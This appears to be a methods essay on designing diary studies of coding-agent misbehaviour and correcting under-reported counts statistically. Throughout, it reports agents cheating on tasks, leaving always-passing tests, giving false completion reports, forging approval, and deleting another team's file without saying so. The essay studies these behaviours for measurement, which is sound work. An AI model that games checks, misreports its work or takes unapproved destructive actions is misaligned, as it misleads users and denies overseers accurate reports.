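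## How to design an incident diary for AI

If users agree to share their logs, outsiders can study incidents without waiting for developers to disclose them. The protocol below is for coding agents because they are heavily used and leave detailed records. Its main purpose is to compare two models. The numbers are starting points that researchers should revise after a pilot.

| Part of the protocol | Choice |
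|---|---|
| Participants | 240 professional developers who use a coding agent on most working days |
| Length | 28 days each, with 20 people starting every week for 12 weeks |
| Exposure | Software counts every request |
| Entries | A report button, plus an evening question that needs an answer |
| Models | Two, which the software assigns at random to each new task without naming them |
| Comparison groups | 40 people get two prompts a day, and 40 share their logs but keep no diary |
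| Planted faults | Four each for half of the 200 diary keepers |
| Payment | A fixed sum, plus a bonus for answering the evening question either way |

### Recruiting and training participants

Researchers should invite people at random from a list, such as one of developers at several companies, because an open call for stories about AI would attract people who already had one. The first invitation can describe a study of how people work with agents, and the consent form can then explain that the subject is misbehaviour. Researchers should record how many people drop out at each step. The results will apply to developers at those companies but not, for example, to students using chatbots.

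Before the diary starts, participants take a short test of their programming skill and learn the definition of misbehaviour. They then practise by sorting about 20 transcripts into misbehaviour, honest error, product fault and misunderstanding. Researchers often neglect this preparation. *Content validity and methodological considerations in ecological momentary assessment studies* (Degroote, DeSmet and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 experience-sampling studies of physical activity. Only five reported training participants, 12 published all their questions, and none had checked whether the questions covered what they were meant to measure.

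The software logs every request, along with its time, the model, the length of the task, and whether the participant was approving commands or had left the agent to work alone, so participants don't have to estimate how much they used the agent.

### Recording that nothing happened

Participants press a button in the coding tool when they notice misbehaviour. Every evening they also get one question: "Did the agent do anything today that went against your instructions or interests, or mislead you?" They can answer "yes", "no" or "I didn't use it". If they don't answer, researchers treat the day as missing, not as free of incidents.

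The Angelman syndrome seizure diary shows why people need to record a "no" on days without an incident. In *Enabling endpoint development for interventional clinical trials in individuals with Angelman syndrome*, carers kept two diaries on a phone supplied by the study. They had to fill in the sleep diary every morning, so the researchers could measure completion, which fell from 56% of days in the first half of the year to 48% in the second. The seizure diary didn't require a daily answer. Carers logged 631 seizures in 18 people, most of whom had fewer in their last 90 days than in their first 90. The researchers suspected that the carers had become less diligent, but couldn't confirm this without a completion rate.

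Suppose a participant makes 560 requests over 20 working days but answers the evening question on only ten of them, logging two incidents. Counting all 20 days gives 3.6 incidents per thousand requests. Counting only the ten answered days, which had 280 requests, gives 7.1. The second figure is better unless the unanswered days differed from the answered ones, for example because the participant skipped the question on the busiest days.

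A "no" means only that the participant was still taking part and had noticed nothing. Participants may also answer "no" carelessly, since it is usually the quickest way to finish a form. To remove that incentive, the software should follow a "no" with a short question about one of the day's sessions, such as whether the participant checked the result. This question should take about as long to answer as the follow-up to a "yes".

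### What goes into an entry

Pressing the button saves the whole session, including the agent's commands and their output. The participant adds what they had asked for, what the agent did, and when they found out. On a separate page, they attribute the event to misbehaviour, an honest mistake, a software fault or their own wording, or say they are unsure. Separating this question lets participants report an event even if they blame their own wording.

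The form should have few other questions. In the Angelman syndrome study, carers left the recovery time blank for 17% of seizures and the type of seizure for 14%.

Two reviewers read each transcript without knowing the participant's explanation or the model's name. They also read a random sample of sessions without entries, mixed in with the reported sessions so that they can't tell which are which. This sample needs to be large because, if 2% of requests involve misbehaviour, reviewers have to read 2,000 to find about 40 cases.

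Reviewers make mistakes too. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can be unreliable at spotting agents that pass a task's checks while violating its intent. Researchers can test the reviewers by including some sessions with planted faults.

### Telling fatigue from real change

If participants start at different times, researchers can separate a change in the model from a change in the participants. In the earlier example, participants log 15 incidents in their first week and 10 in each later week, although the model hasn't changed. If equal numbers of participants are in their first, second, third and fourth weeks at any time, every calendar week has about 11 entries, and fatigue no longer looks like an improvement in the model.

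This balance takes three weeks to build up, so comparisons over time should begin in the fourth. Researchers should also assign start dates at random. If people chose their own, the keenest participants might start first, and later groups might log less for that reason.

To measure reactivity, researchers randomly assign 40 participants to receive two diary prompts a day and another 40 to share their logs without keeping a diary. If the diary keepers give the agent shorter tasks than the other group does, the diary has probably changed how they work. With 40 people in each group, researchers would detect only large differences.

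### Assigning the models and hiding their names

When a participant opens a new task, the software randomly picks one of the two models and keeps it until the task is finished. Random assignment stops people from giving the hard work to the model they consider better, and keeping the same model throughout makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem. Some participants may restart a task to try to get the other model, so the software should log restarts.

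Hiding the models' names matters because people have favourites. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* had trusted Claude for writing ever since it first struck them as calm and clear. Another chose models based on what experts wrote about them on LinkedIn. A user with a favourite may excuse its false report as a slip but log the same report from another model. Hiding the names also prevents participants from becoming cautious with only one model after an incident.

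If a participant asks the agent which model it is, the agent should reply that the study hides this. Giving a false name would itself mislead the user. At the end of the study, participants guess which model did each of several tasks. If they do much better than chance, the models' style revealed which was which.

Random assignment inconveniences users when it sends them to a model that lacks their background information. Four of the ten participants in *One Is Not Enough* sometimes stayed with a model because it already had this information. The software should therefore give both models the same notes about the user and the project.

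One model's misbehaviour might also spread to the other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted cheated too. In a diary study, one model might leave a test that always passes in the project's code, and the other might copy it a week later. Where possible, researchers should choose tasks in separate parts of the code, and reviewers should note when one model has built on the other's work.

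### Planted faults

Researchers can plant faults to measure how much participants miss. The software might change an agent's closing report to say that it ran 14 tests when it ran 12, or add an empty file after the user has asked for no new files. The researchers know about every planted fault, so the share that participants log directly measures sensitivity for faults of that kind.

For years, airport X-ray systems have projected images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real baggage, typically for 1–4% of bags. The security officers know about this. When an officer presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the projected image.

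Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years. Officers who found more projected items were more likely to catch testers smuggling real ones. Overall, though, officers found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Researchers running a diary study should likewise expect participants to miss a larger share of real misbehaviour than of planted faults.

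The airport needed about 100 projections per officer to tell good officers from poor ones with modest reliability, and more once most officers were finding nearly all of them. A diary study can't plant that many faults per person, but it can estimate the group's logging rate without ranking participants. If 100 people each receive four planted faults and log 20% of the 400 overall, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 16% to 24%, or somewhat wider because some people log more readily than others.

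Planting more faults would make the estimate more precise but could change what it measures. Buser and colleagues note that people are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and airports use projections partly to counter this. If 2% of requests led to real misbehaviour, a participant who makes 560 requests would meet about 11 cases. Planting faults in 2.9% of requests, the rate of projections at that airport, would add about 16 planted ones, which could make participants unusually alert and so distort the diary's results. Half of the diary keepers therefore get only four planted faults each, and the other half get none. If those with planted faults also log more real incidents, the planting has probably changed their behaviour.

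Planted faults can also help explain a trend. If news about AI misbehaviour makes users more watchful, they should log more of the planted faults as well as more real incidents. If only the logged real incidents increase, the model is a more likely cause. This comparison requires the planted faults to stay equally hard to notice throughout the study.

#### Do planted faults resemble deception?

Some airport projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The flaws seem to have little effect on detection. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same three researchers, estimates that officers would miss 12.8% of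 projections instead of 11.7% if none were badly aligned with the rest of the bag.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large collection of items that represent the real threats. For AI, researchers could build such a collection from confirmed incidents by reusing the wording of actual false reports. They should include subtle faults as well as obvious ones, and replace the items regularly so participants don't learn to recognise them.

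A planted false report, even a realistic one, may be easier to expose than real deception. If a participant asks whether all 14 tests ran, an honest agent will check its log and say that 12 did, while a deceptive agent might invent an excuse. Researchers could instruct the agent to keep up the lie, but participants who agreed to harmless errors have not agreed to that. Planted faults also can't show that one model hides its misbehaviour better than another, because the researchers decide how visible each fault is.

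A diary study could test how much misbehaviour participants log by including a few tasks that give the model an opportunity to cheat, instead of planting faults. Efroni describes test tasks in which the way to cheat is detectable, so software can record whether the agent takes it. Researchers could then see how many of these cheats participants log. Unlike a planted fault, the cheating would be the model's own behaviour, as would any attempt to hide it. Researchers would have to leave these tasks out of the misbehaviour rate, because they make cheating easier than it is in ordinary work.

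#### Consent and trust

The consent form should explain that some sessions will contain harmless, deliberate errors, and give examples, but not say when the errors will occur. The errors must not affect anyone who hasn't agreed to take part, so the software should remove each one before the code leaves the participant's computer. It should remove any that remain that evening, after the participant has answered the daily question. Researchers should exclude work on medical devices and other systems where a mistake could hurt someone.

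Researchers should also tell participants about each fault that evening. This will probably make them better at spotting the next one, as feedback did for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Keeping the faults secret until the end of the study would avoid this, but participants might then make decisions based on a false report, so it is better to tell them and check whether they log more of the later faults.

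Participants may also dismiss a real incident as one of the researchers' tests. Similarly, airport officers who see threats only as projected test images may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projection. Participants should therefore treat every incident as real, and the software should wait until they have logged it before revealing whether it was planted. Participants who trust the agent less because of planted faults may give it shorter tasks, and researchers can check the logs for this.

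### How many people the study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in misbehaviour from 2% to 1% of interactions, either between two models or between two versions of one. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-entry rate of 0.1%, participants make an entry for 0.498% of interactions in the first case and 0.299% in the second. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. The number of interactions needed for each model is then

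*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)] / (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two entry rates. This gives about 15,700 interactions per model, which would produce about 78 entries for one and 47 for the other.

Sensitivity has a large effect on this number. The study would need 6,800 interactions if participants logged 40% of misbehaviours and 39,700 if they logged 10%. A false-entry rate of 0.5% instead of 0.1% would raise the original number to about 32,500. The savings from needing fewer interactions may therefore exceed the cost of training participants well.

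The formula treats interactions as independent, but entries cluster within users because some people report much more than others. If everyone uses a model equally often, researchers should multiply the number it gives by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of interactions per person with that model and *ρ* measures how alike one person's interactions are. If the standard deviation of people's entry rates equals their average, *ρ* is about 0.004.

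With 28 requests on each of 20 working days, a participant has 560 interactions, or 280 with each model:

| Assumption | Interactions per model | Diary keepers |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 15,700 | 57 |
| Entry rates vary between people | 33,300 | 119 |
| Amount of use varies as widely | 50,900 | 182 |

The figure of 200 diary keepers comes from the last row, with a small margin for dropouts. It is probably cautious, because everyone uses both models and a person who logs readily for one tends to do so for the other. But *ρ* is a guess until a pilot measures it.

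A study of this size is much worse at tracking a trend. Once recruitment is steady, about 67 people keep diaries at a time, recording about 4,700 interactions a week with each model. Even without clustering, researchers would need more than three weeks of data on each side of an update to detect that misbehaviour had halved. With clustering they would need considerably longer, so they would have to recruit more people each week or extend the study.

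### A check against models known to differ

Researchers should check whether a diary can detect a large difference between models before trusting it to detect small ones. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures suitable for this test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of test runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (东方财富网, 2026) gives 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

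A pilot could include these three models and check whether participants' entries rank them in the same order. Models with closer rates would be a poor test because the estimates are imprecise. 东方财富网 reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The pilot can be fairly small, even if the gap in daily use is much narrower than in the tests. Researchers need about 2,600 interactions per model, before allowing for clustering, to distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 1% from one of 4%, assuming the same sensitivity and false-entry rate as before. Participants should use these models only on copies of low-stakes projects, since at least one model may cheat often.

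The diary isn't necessarily wrong if its ranking differs from the tests' ranking. Test designers choose situations in which an agent can cheat, and these may be rare in a developer's normal week. Agents may also behave differently when others are present, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

Cheating is also only one kind of misbehaviour. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild classifies 3,607 unverified user reports. Its software labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, or doing more than the user wanted, and 6.0% as reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures. Users may rarely encounter reward hacking, or they may rarely notice it.

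Some of the harm in the tests would not reach the user. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The person who gave the instruction would have seen only that there was more space.

Reviewers can check the transcripts to see which explanation is right. If they find that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated often but participants seldom logged it, the diary failed. If they find little cheating, the test result didn't apply to these users' work, and researchers need another pair of models to check the diary.

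### Privacy, employers and payment

Transcripts from work can contain passwords, customers' details and unreleased code. The software should remove passwords and names on the participant's own computer, and the participant should be able to delete other passages before sharing a session, or withhold it entirely. Some companies will not let transcripts leave their systems. In that case, reviewers could work on the company's systems and take away only their judgements and the counts.

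Withholding transcripts can bias the results. If participants withhold mainly sessions from confidential projects, the confirmed incidents will come mostly from less important work. Participants who withhold a transcript should therefore still share the number of requests and a one-line description of any incident, so that researchers can see whether the withheld sessions had more incidents than the rest.

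The employer has to agree to the study but should not see anyone's entries or score on the planted faults. Otherwise developers may not report incidents that could make them look careless or lead the employer to withdraw the agent. The study needs an exception for urgent dangers, such as an agent publishing customers' data. The consent form should specify who will be told about such a case and how much they will be told.

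Paying people for each entry would encourage them to invent incidents. If one model misbehaves in 2% of interactions and the other in 1%, 200 diary keepers should make about 450 entries. If each also invented one incident a week, they would add 800 false entries. Requiring a transcript makes invention harder, but participants could still submit trivial events. Paying only for confirmed incidents would reward people for provoking the agent.

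Families in the Angelman syndrome study got priority screening for future drug trials after taking part for six months, however many seizures they logged. This gave them no reason to invent seizures, but also no reason to keep filling in the diary. Paying people the same bonus whether they answer "yes" or "no" to the evening question rewards regular reporting without favouring either answer.

Participants' pay should not depend on how many planted faults they find, although some airports reward or penalise security officers for their scores on similar tests. People paid for each fault they find would check the agent's work more closely than ordinary users do, so their diaries would overstate how much misbehaviour ordinary users notice.

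## How to correct diary counts statistically

Even well-trained participants will probably miss most misbehaviours, so researchers have to estimate how many were missed. Suppose participants make entries for 50 of 10,000 interactions, leaving 9,950 without one, and reviewers confirm 40 of the entries. Suppose also that the true number of misbehaviours is 200, or 2% of interactions. The researchers don't know this number, but we can compare it with the estimate each correction gives.

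### Using known error rates

If researchers know the sensitivity *s* and the false-entry rate *f*, they can rearrange the count equation to find the misbehaviour rate:

*p* = (*D*/*N* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for screening tests. Subtracting *f* takes out the false entries, and dividing by *s* − *f* makes up for the misbehaviours that participants missed. With 50 entries in 10,000 interactions and a false-entry rate of 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the sensitivity:

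| Sensitivity | Estimated misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 1.3% |

The formula's result doesn't show whether the sensitivity is wrong. Participants who log 20% of planted faults might log only 10% of real misbehaviours, and the formula would then give a rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that error rates measured in one group must also hold in the group under study.

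A small error in *f* matters too. If researchers assumed 0.6% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would be −0.5%. A negative rate usually means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports such rates after correcting the results of an AI judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of how often the judge wrongly passed items was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

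Diary researchers do not need *f* if they review every entry. They then divide the 40 confirmed entries by 10,000 × 0.20, which again gives 2%. If they knew the sensitivity exactly, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.4% to 2.6%. Estimating the sensitivity from 400 planted faults would widen the interval to 1.3% to 2.7%, and estimating it from only 40 would widen it to 0.6% to 3.4%.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how a small validation sample can make a corrected estimate very imprecise. In an East African study, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate from only 32 people without HIV.

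Comparing models requires a separate sensitivity for each. In the earlier example of concealment, model A had 50 entries and model B had 34, although B misbehaved more. Applying A's sensitivity of 20% to both gives estimated rates of 2.0% for A and 1.2% for B, so they are still in the wrong order after the correction. Using B's own sensitivity of 8% gives the correct rate for B, 3.0%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler shows that this bias grows as *s* − *f* shrinks, and the example diary's *s* − *f* is already low, at about 0.2.

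### Auditing interactions without an entry

Researchers can estimate the missed misbehaviours directly by reading a random sample of the interactions that participants didn't log. If *C* is the number of confirmed entries, *U* the number of unlogged interactions, *n* the number audited and *k* the number of misbehaviours the auditors find, then

estimated misbehaviours = *C* + *k* × *U*/*n*

Suppose auditors read 500 of the 9,950 unlogged interactions and find eight misbehaviours. At that rate, participants missed about 159 cases. Adding the 40 confirmed cases gives 199, or 2.0% of interactions, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.5%. Participants therefore logged about 20% of misbehaviours, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 37%.

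Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, use this estimator to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. They combined recurrences recorded in a cancer registry with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. The method makes no assumption about which cases the registry, or the diary, records, but the audit sample has to be random, and researchers should draw it only after participants have finished logging. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) gives the same advice for disease testing, because an earlier audit could affect who comes forward.

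The estimate also depends on the auditors' judgement. Each transcript they read stands for about 20, so each false alarm adds about 20 misbehaviours to the estimate. If auditors wrongly flagged 1% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, they would add about five false cases to the eight real ones, and the estimated rate would rise from 2% to 3%.

The diary adds little precision here. A random audit of 500 interactions drawn from all 10,000 would find about ten misbehaviours, which gives an interval of 1.0% to 3.6% without any diary. The diary catches only a fifth of the cases, so the other four-fifths still have to be estimated from the audit. However, the diary provides 40 confirmed cases to study, while the audit alone would provide about ten.

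A random audit is weakest for very rare events. Suppose an agent forges its user's approval once in 2,000 interactions. An audit of 500 interactions would have a 78% chance of finding no cases. Finding none would still leave a rate of up to about 0.6% plausible, 12 times the true rate. To show that the rate was below 0.05%, auditors would have to read about 6,000 transcripts without finding a case.

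The result applies only to the kind of use the transcripts came from. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, points out that drawing more transcripts makes an audit's rate more precise but doesn't make it apply to other users or tasks.

### Auditing risky interactions more often

To find more cases with the same effort, researchers can have software score each interaction for risk and audit the high-scoring ones more often. Each misbehaviour they find then counts as one divided by its chance of selection. In this example, the software rates 450 of the unlogged interactions as high risk:

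| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged interactions | 450 | 9,500 |
| Audited | 250 | 250 |
| Misbehaviours found | 67 | 1 |
| Interactions that each audited one represents | 1.8 | 38 |
| Estimated misbehaviours | 121 | 38 |

The total is again about 159, and its standard error falls from about 54 misbehaviours with simple random sampling to about 39. The weights are essential because, without them, 68 cases in 500 would give an estimate of more than 1,300 missed misbehaviours.

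*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs every day. Risk scores raised the share of violations in its samples 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. But using the fourth power of the score, which concentrates the audit far more on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

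The method can fail badly if the software gives low scores to some real cases. In the example, the single low-risk misbehaviour accounts for 38 of the 159 missed misbehaviours. Auditors would have about a 35% chance of finding none in that group. They would then estimate 121, with a standard error of only about eight, and feel sure of a figure that was a quarter too low.

This seems to have happened in a test on credit card fraud by Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the prediction model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. Three methods used the model to choose which 2.5% of transactions to label. Their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling. Well-concealed AI misbehaviour is likely to get low risk scores too, so researchers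 should audit a substantial random sample of the low-risk group.

Measuring how much the software itself misses is also hard. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. But they struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

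### Correcting an AI auditor with human checks

An AI auditor could read all 9,950 unlogged interactions, but it would make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference estimates those mistakes from a random sample that people also check:

estimated rate = AI's rate in all transcripts + average of (human label − AI label) in the checked sample

A label is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for none. The table shows two auditors that each detect six of the eight misbehaviours in a random 500 transcripts, but differ in how many false alarms they raise:

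| | Precise auditor | Noisy auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in all 9,950 transcripts | 139 (1.4%) | 299 (3.0%) |
| Flags in the 500 checked | 7 | 15 |
| Misbehaviours people found in the 500 | 8 | 8 |
| Correction | +0.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Estimated rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Standard error | 0.35 points | 0.66 points |

Both estimates imply about 159 missed misbehaviours. But the human checks alone would have a standard error of 0.56 points, so adding the noisy AI auditor makes the estimate less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that the basic method doesn't always improve on the checked labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving poor predictions less weight.

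*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, with good tuning, the number of human checks needed falls by roughly *R*², the share of the variation in the human labels that the AI's labels explain. In the example, that would save about 64% of the checks with the precise auditor and 29% with the noisy one.

The people checking the AI must work from a random sample. If participants withhold transcripts in which an agent did something embarrassing, the sample won't show how often the AI errs on those transcripts. Researchers also shouldn't use the same 500 transcripts both to adjust the AI's instructions and to make the correction, because the AI would then seem more accurate than it is and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

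Reviewers should not see the AI's verdict before giving their own. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people's answers towards the AI's. If the reviewer and the AI both miss a misbehaviour, a correction based on their disagreements can't account for it.

Researchers could instead apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the AI's flags, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges. But in Fiedler's simulations of comparisons between models, PPI++ performed better than that formula when the judge was poor.

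### Comparing two overlapping sources

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers can treat a diary and an automated screen of transcripts as the two catches. This is called capture–recapture, and its simplest formula is

estimated total = cases in source 1 × cases in source 2 / cases in both

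Suppose the diary has 40 confirmed cases, the screen has 80 and 24 are in both. The screen found 24 of the diary's 40 cases, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all misbehaviours, the total is 80/0.6, or about 133.

The true total is 200, so this estimate is a third too low. Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces bias in small samples, gives 132. The 95% interval, calculated as in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two sources of disease reports, is 105 to 158. It excludes the true total because it accounts for chance but not for sources that tend to record the same cases.

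A deleted folder is easy for both the user and the software to detect, while a subtle false report can escape both. These invented figures would produce the counts in the example:

| | Conspicuous | Hidden | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True misbehaviours | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| In the diary | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by the screen | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| In both | 23 | 1 | 24 |

The screen found 60% of the diary's cases only because most of those were conspicuous. It found 35% of the cases that were not in the diary. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 81 conspicuous and 112 hidden misbehaviours, which is close to the true numbers. But the estimate for hidden misbehaviours depends on a single case found by both the diary and the screen, and would have been 56 if there had been two.

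The estimate can also be too high if users mostly log incidents in sessions they watch and the screen mostly finds incidents in unattended sessions, because the overlap will then be small. Poor record matching also inflates the estimate. If researchers failed to recognise four of the 24 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 133 to 160.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can test whether pairs of them depend on each other. But *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* found that all its sources were dependent, so its model had to include every pairwise link. For AI incidents, a third source such as public posts would probably over-represent the same conspicuous cases as the diary. The overlap between the Loss of Control Observatory and the AI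 Incident Database has the same weakness because both depend on incidents that people noticed and publicised.

Doerfler and colleagues point out that two sources are independent by design if one of them is a random sample. It is therefore much better to pair a diary with a random audit than with an automated screen.

### Filling in missing days

On days when participants don't answer the evening question, the software still records how much they used the agent. Researchers can use this to give more weight to answered days that resemble the missing ones. Suppose participants answer less often on busy days, when they also log more incidents per interaction:

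| | Ordinary days | Busy days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions on answered days | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Interactions on unanswered days | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Confirmed entries | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 2.5 | |
| Weighted entries | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The weight is the number of interactions on all days divided by the number on answered days. Weighting raises the rate from 4.0 entries per thousand interactions to 4.7. Researchers still have to correct this rate for sensitivity. If sensitivity is 20%, the estimated misbehaviour rate is 2.3% with weighting and 2.0% without it.

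Multiple imputation fills in the missing days instead. A model predicts how many entries each missing day would have had, based on similar days and people, and researchers draw several plausible values for each day from it. In the example, five rounds might add 24, 33, 28, 36 and 29 entries, an average of 30, which is the same number that weighting adds. Researchers analyse each completed dataset separately and use the differences between the results to widen the confidence interval. Filling in each gap only once would make the interval too narrow, because it treats guesses as recorded data.

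Both methods assume that answered and unanswered days of the same kind have the same rate of entries. This could be false if participants skip the evening question because they are busy repairing work an agent has just ruined. If the unanswered busy days would have had 16 confirmed entries per thousand interactions instead of eight, the correct total would be 94, not 70. The answered days would look the same in either case, so researchers couldn't detect the difference from the diary. The same problem arises when someone drops out after a bad incident without logging it.

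In their review of repeated self-report, Stone and colleagues suggest including the day of the study in the analysis, since people often miss more prompts as time passes. They add that no method can fully protect the analysis when a report's chance of being missing depends on what it would have contained.

A joint model tries to correct for missing reports by estimating both the behaviour and the chance that a report is missing. Cho, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Individual Compliance in Mobile Health*, applied one to a year of daily energy ratings and smartwatch data. The results indicated that people were more likely to have missing activity data on less active days. The model also allowed for runs of missing days, because a quarter of the participants had gone at least a week without rating their energy. Since the missing values were never observed, the model has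 to rely on assumptions about how activity relates to the chance of missing data.

Cho and colleagues say that following up the people who didn't respond would be ideal but is often too costly. A diary study with access to transcripts can more cheaply audit a random sample of interactions from the unanswered days. If auditors find twice as many misbehaviours on those days as on similar answered days, the weighted figure is too low.

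### Separating trends from differences between people

To analyse many users over several weeks, researchers can fit a count model to the daily entries:

log(expected entries) = log(interactions) + *a* + *b* × model + *c* × study day + *d* × calendar week + *u*

Including log(interactions) makes this a model of entries per interaction. The baseline is set by *a*, while *b* compares two AI models (coded 0 and 1), *c* measures fatigue and *d* measures change over calendar time. The value of *u* differs between users because some people log more than others. The exponential of a coefficient is a multiplier. If *c* is −0.02, for example, entries per interaction fall by about 2% a day and are 42% lower on day 28 than on day 1.

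The count model can separate *c* from *d* only if participants start on different dates, as in the design described earlier. If everyone started together, each study day would fall on the same calendar date for every participant.

Ignoring differences between users makes results look too precise. Suppose the 40 confirmed entries came from 20 people with 500 interactions each. If all 20 had the same underlying rate, the 95% range for the count would be about 28 to 52. If instead the standard deviation of their rates equalled the average rate, the range would be about 19 to 61. At a sensitivity of exactly 20%, this variation would widen the interval for the misbehaviour rate from 1.4–2.6% to 0.9–3.1%.

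Researchers can include this variation in a corrected estimate by using a cluster bootstrap, which for a diary means resampling whole participants. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with an AI classifier that compared reviewers' comments on scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew the papers with all their comments, redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and reapplied the Rogan–Gladen formula.

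However, the count model describes diary entries, not misbehaviours. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner and colleagues added a second part for the reporting rate and applied the model to tuberculosis in Brazil. Because counts alone can't separate the true rate from the reporting rate, they had to supply a range for the average reporting rate, based on earlier estimates that the reporting system had detected 84% to 91% of cases.

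Researchers can use planted faults to correct diary counts for changes in participants' sensitivity, meaning the share of faults they log. Suppose confirmed entries per interaction fall by 25% after an update, while the share of planted faults that participants log falls from 20% to 16%. Sensitivity has dropped to 0.8 of its earlier level, so misbehaviour per interaction is 0.75/0.8 of its earlier level, a fall of only about 6%. This assumes that sensitivity to real misbehaviour dropped by the same proportion.

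Evidence from Pinterest also suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on reports alone to follow a trend. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with users' confirmed reports of it.

### When no single estimate is credible

If researchers have no good evidence of sensitivity, such as planted faults or a random audit, they can report the range of rates that fit the data. Without further assumptions, as shown earlier, 40 real entries fit any rate from 0.4% to almost 100%.

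Limits on sensitivity narrow this range:

*C*/(*N* × highest plausible *s*) ≤ *p* ≤ *C*/(*N* × lowest plausible *s*)

If researchers can justify a sensitivity between 10% and 40%, the rate is between 1% and 4%. If they can only justify a sensitivity between 5% and 50%, the rate is between 0.8% and 8%. Sampling error widens both ranges for the rate.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used limits of this kind to estimate how many people had COVID-19 when few had taken a test. The analysis assumed that tests detected 70% to 95% of infections and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as uninfected people. The second assumption means that infection was no more common among the untested than among the tested.

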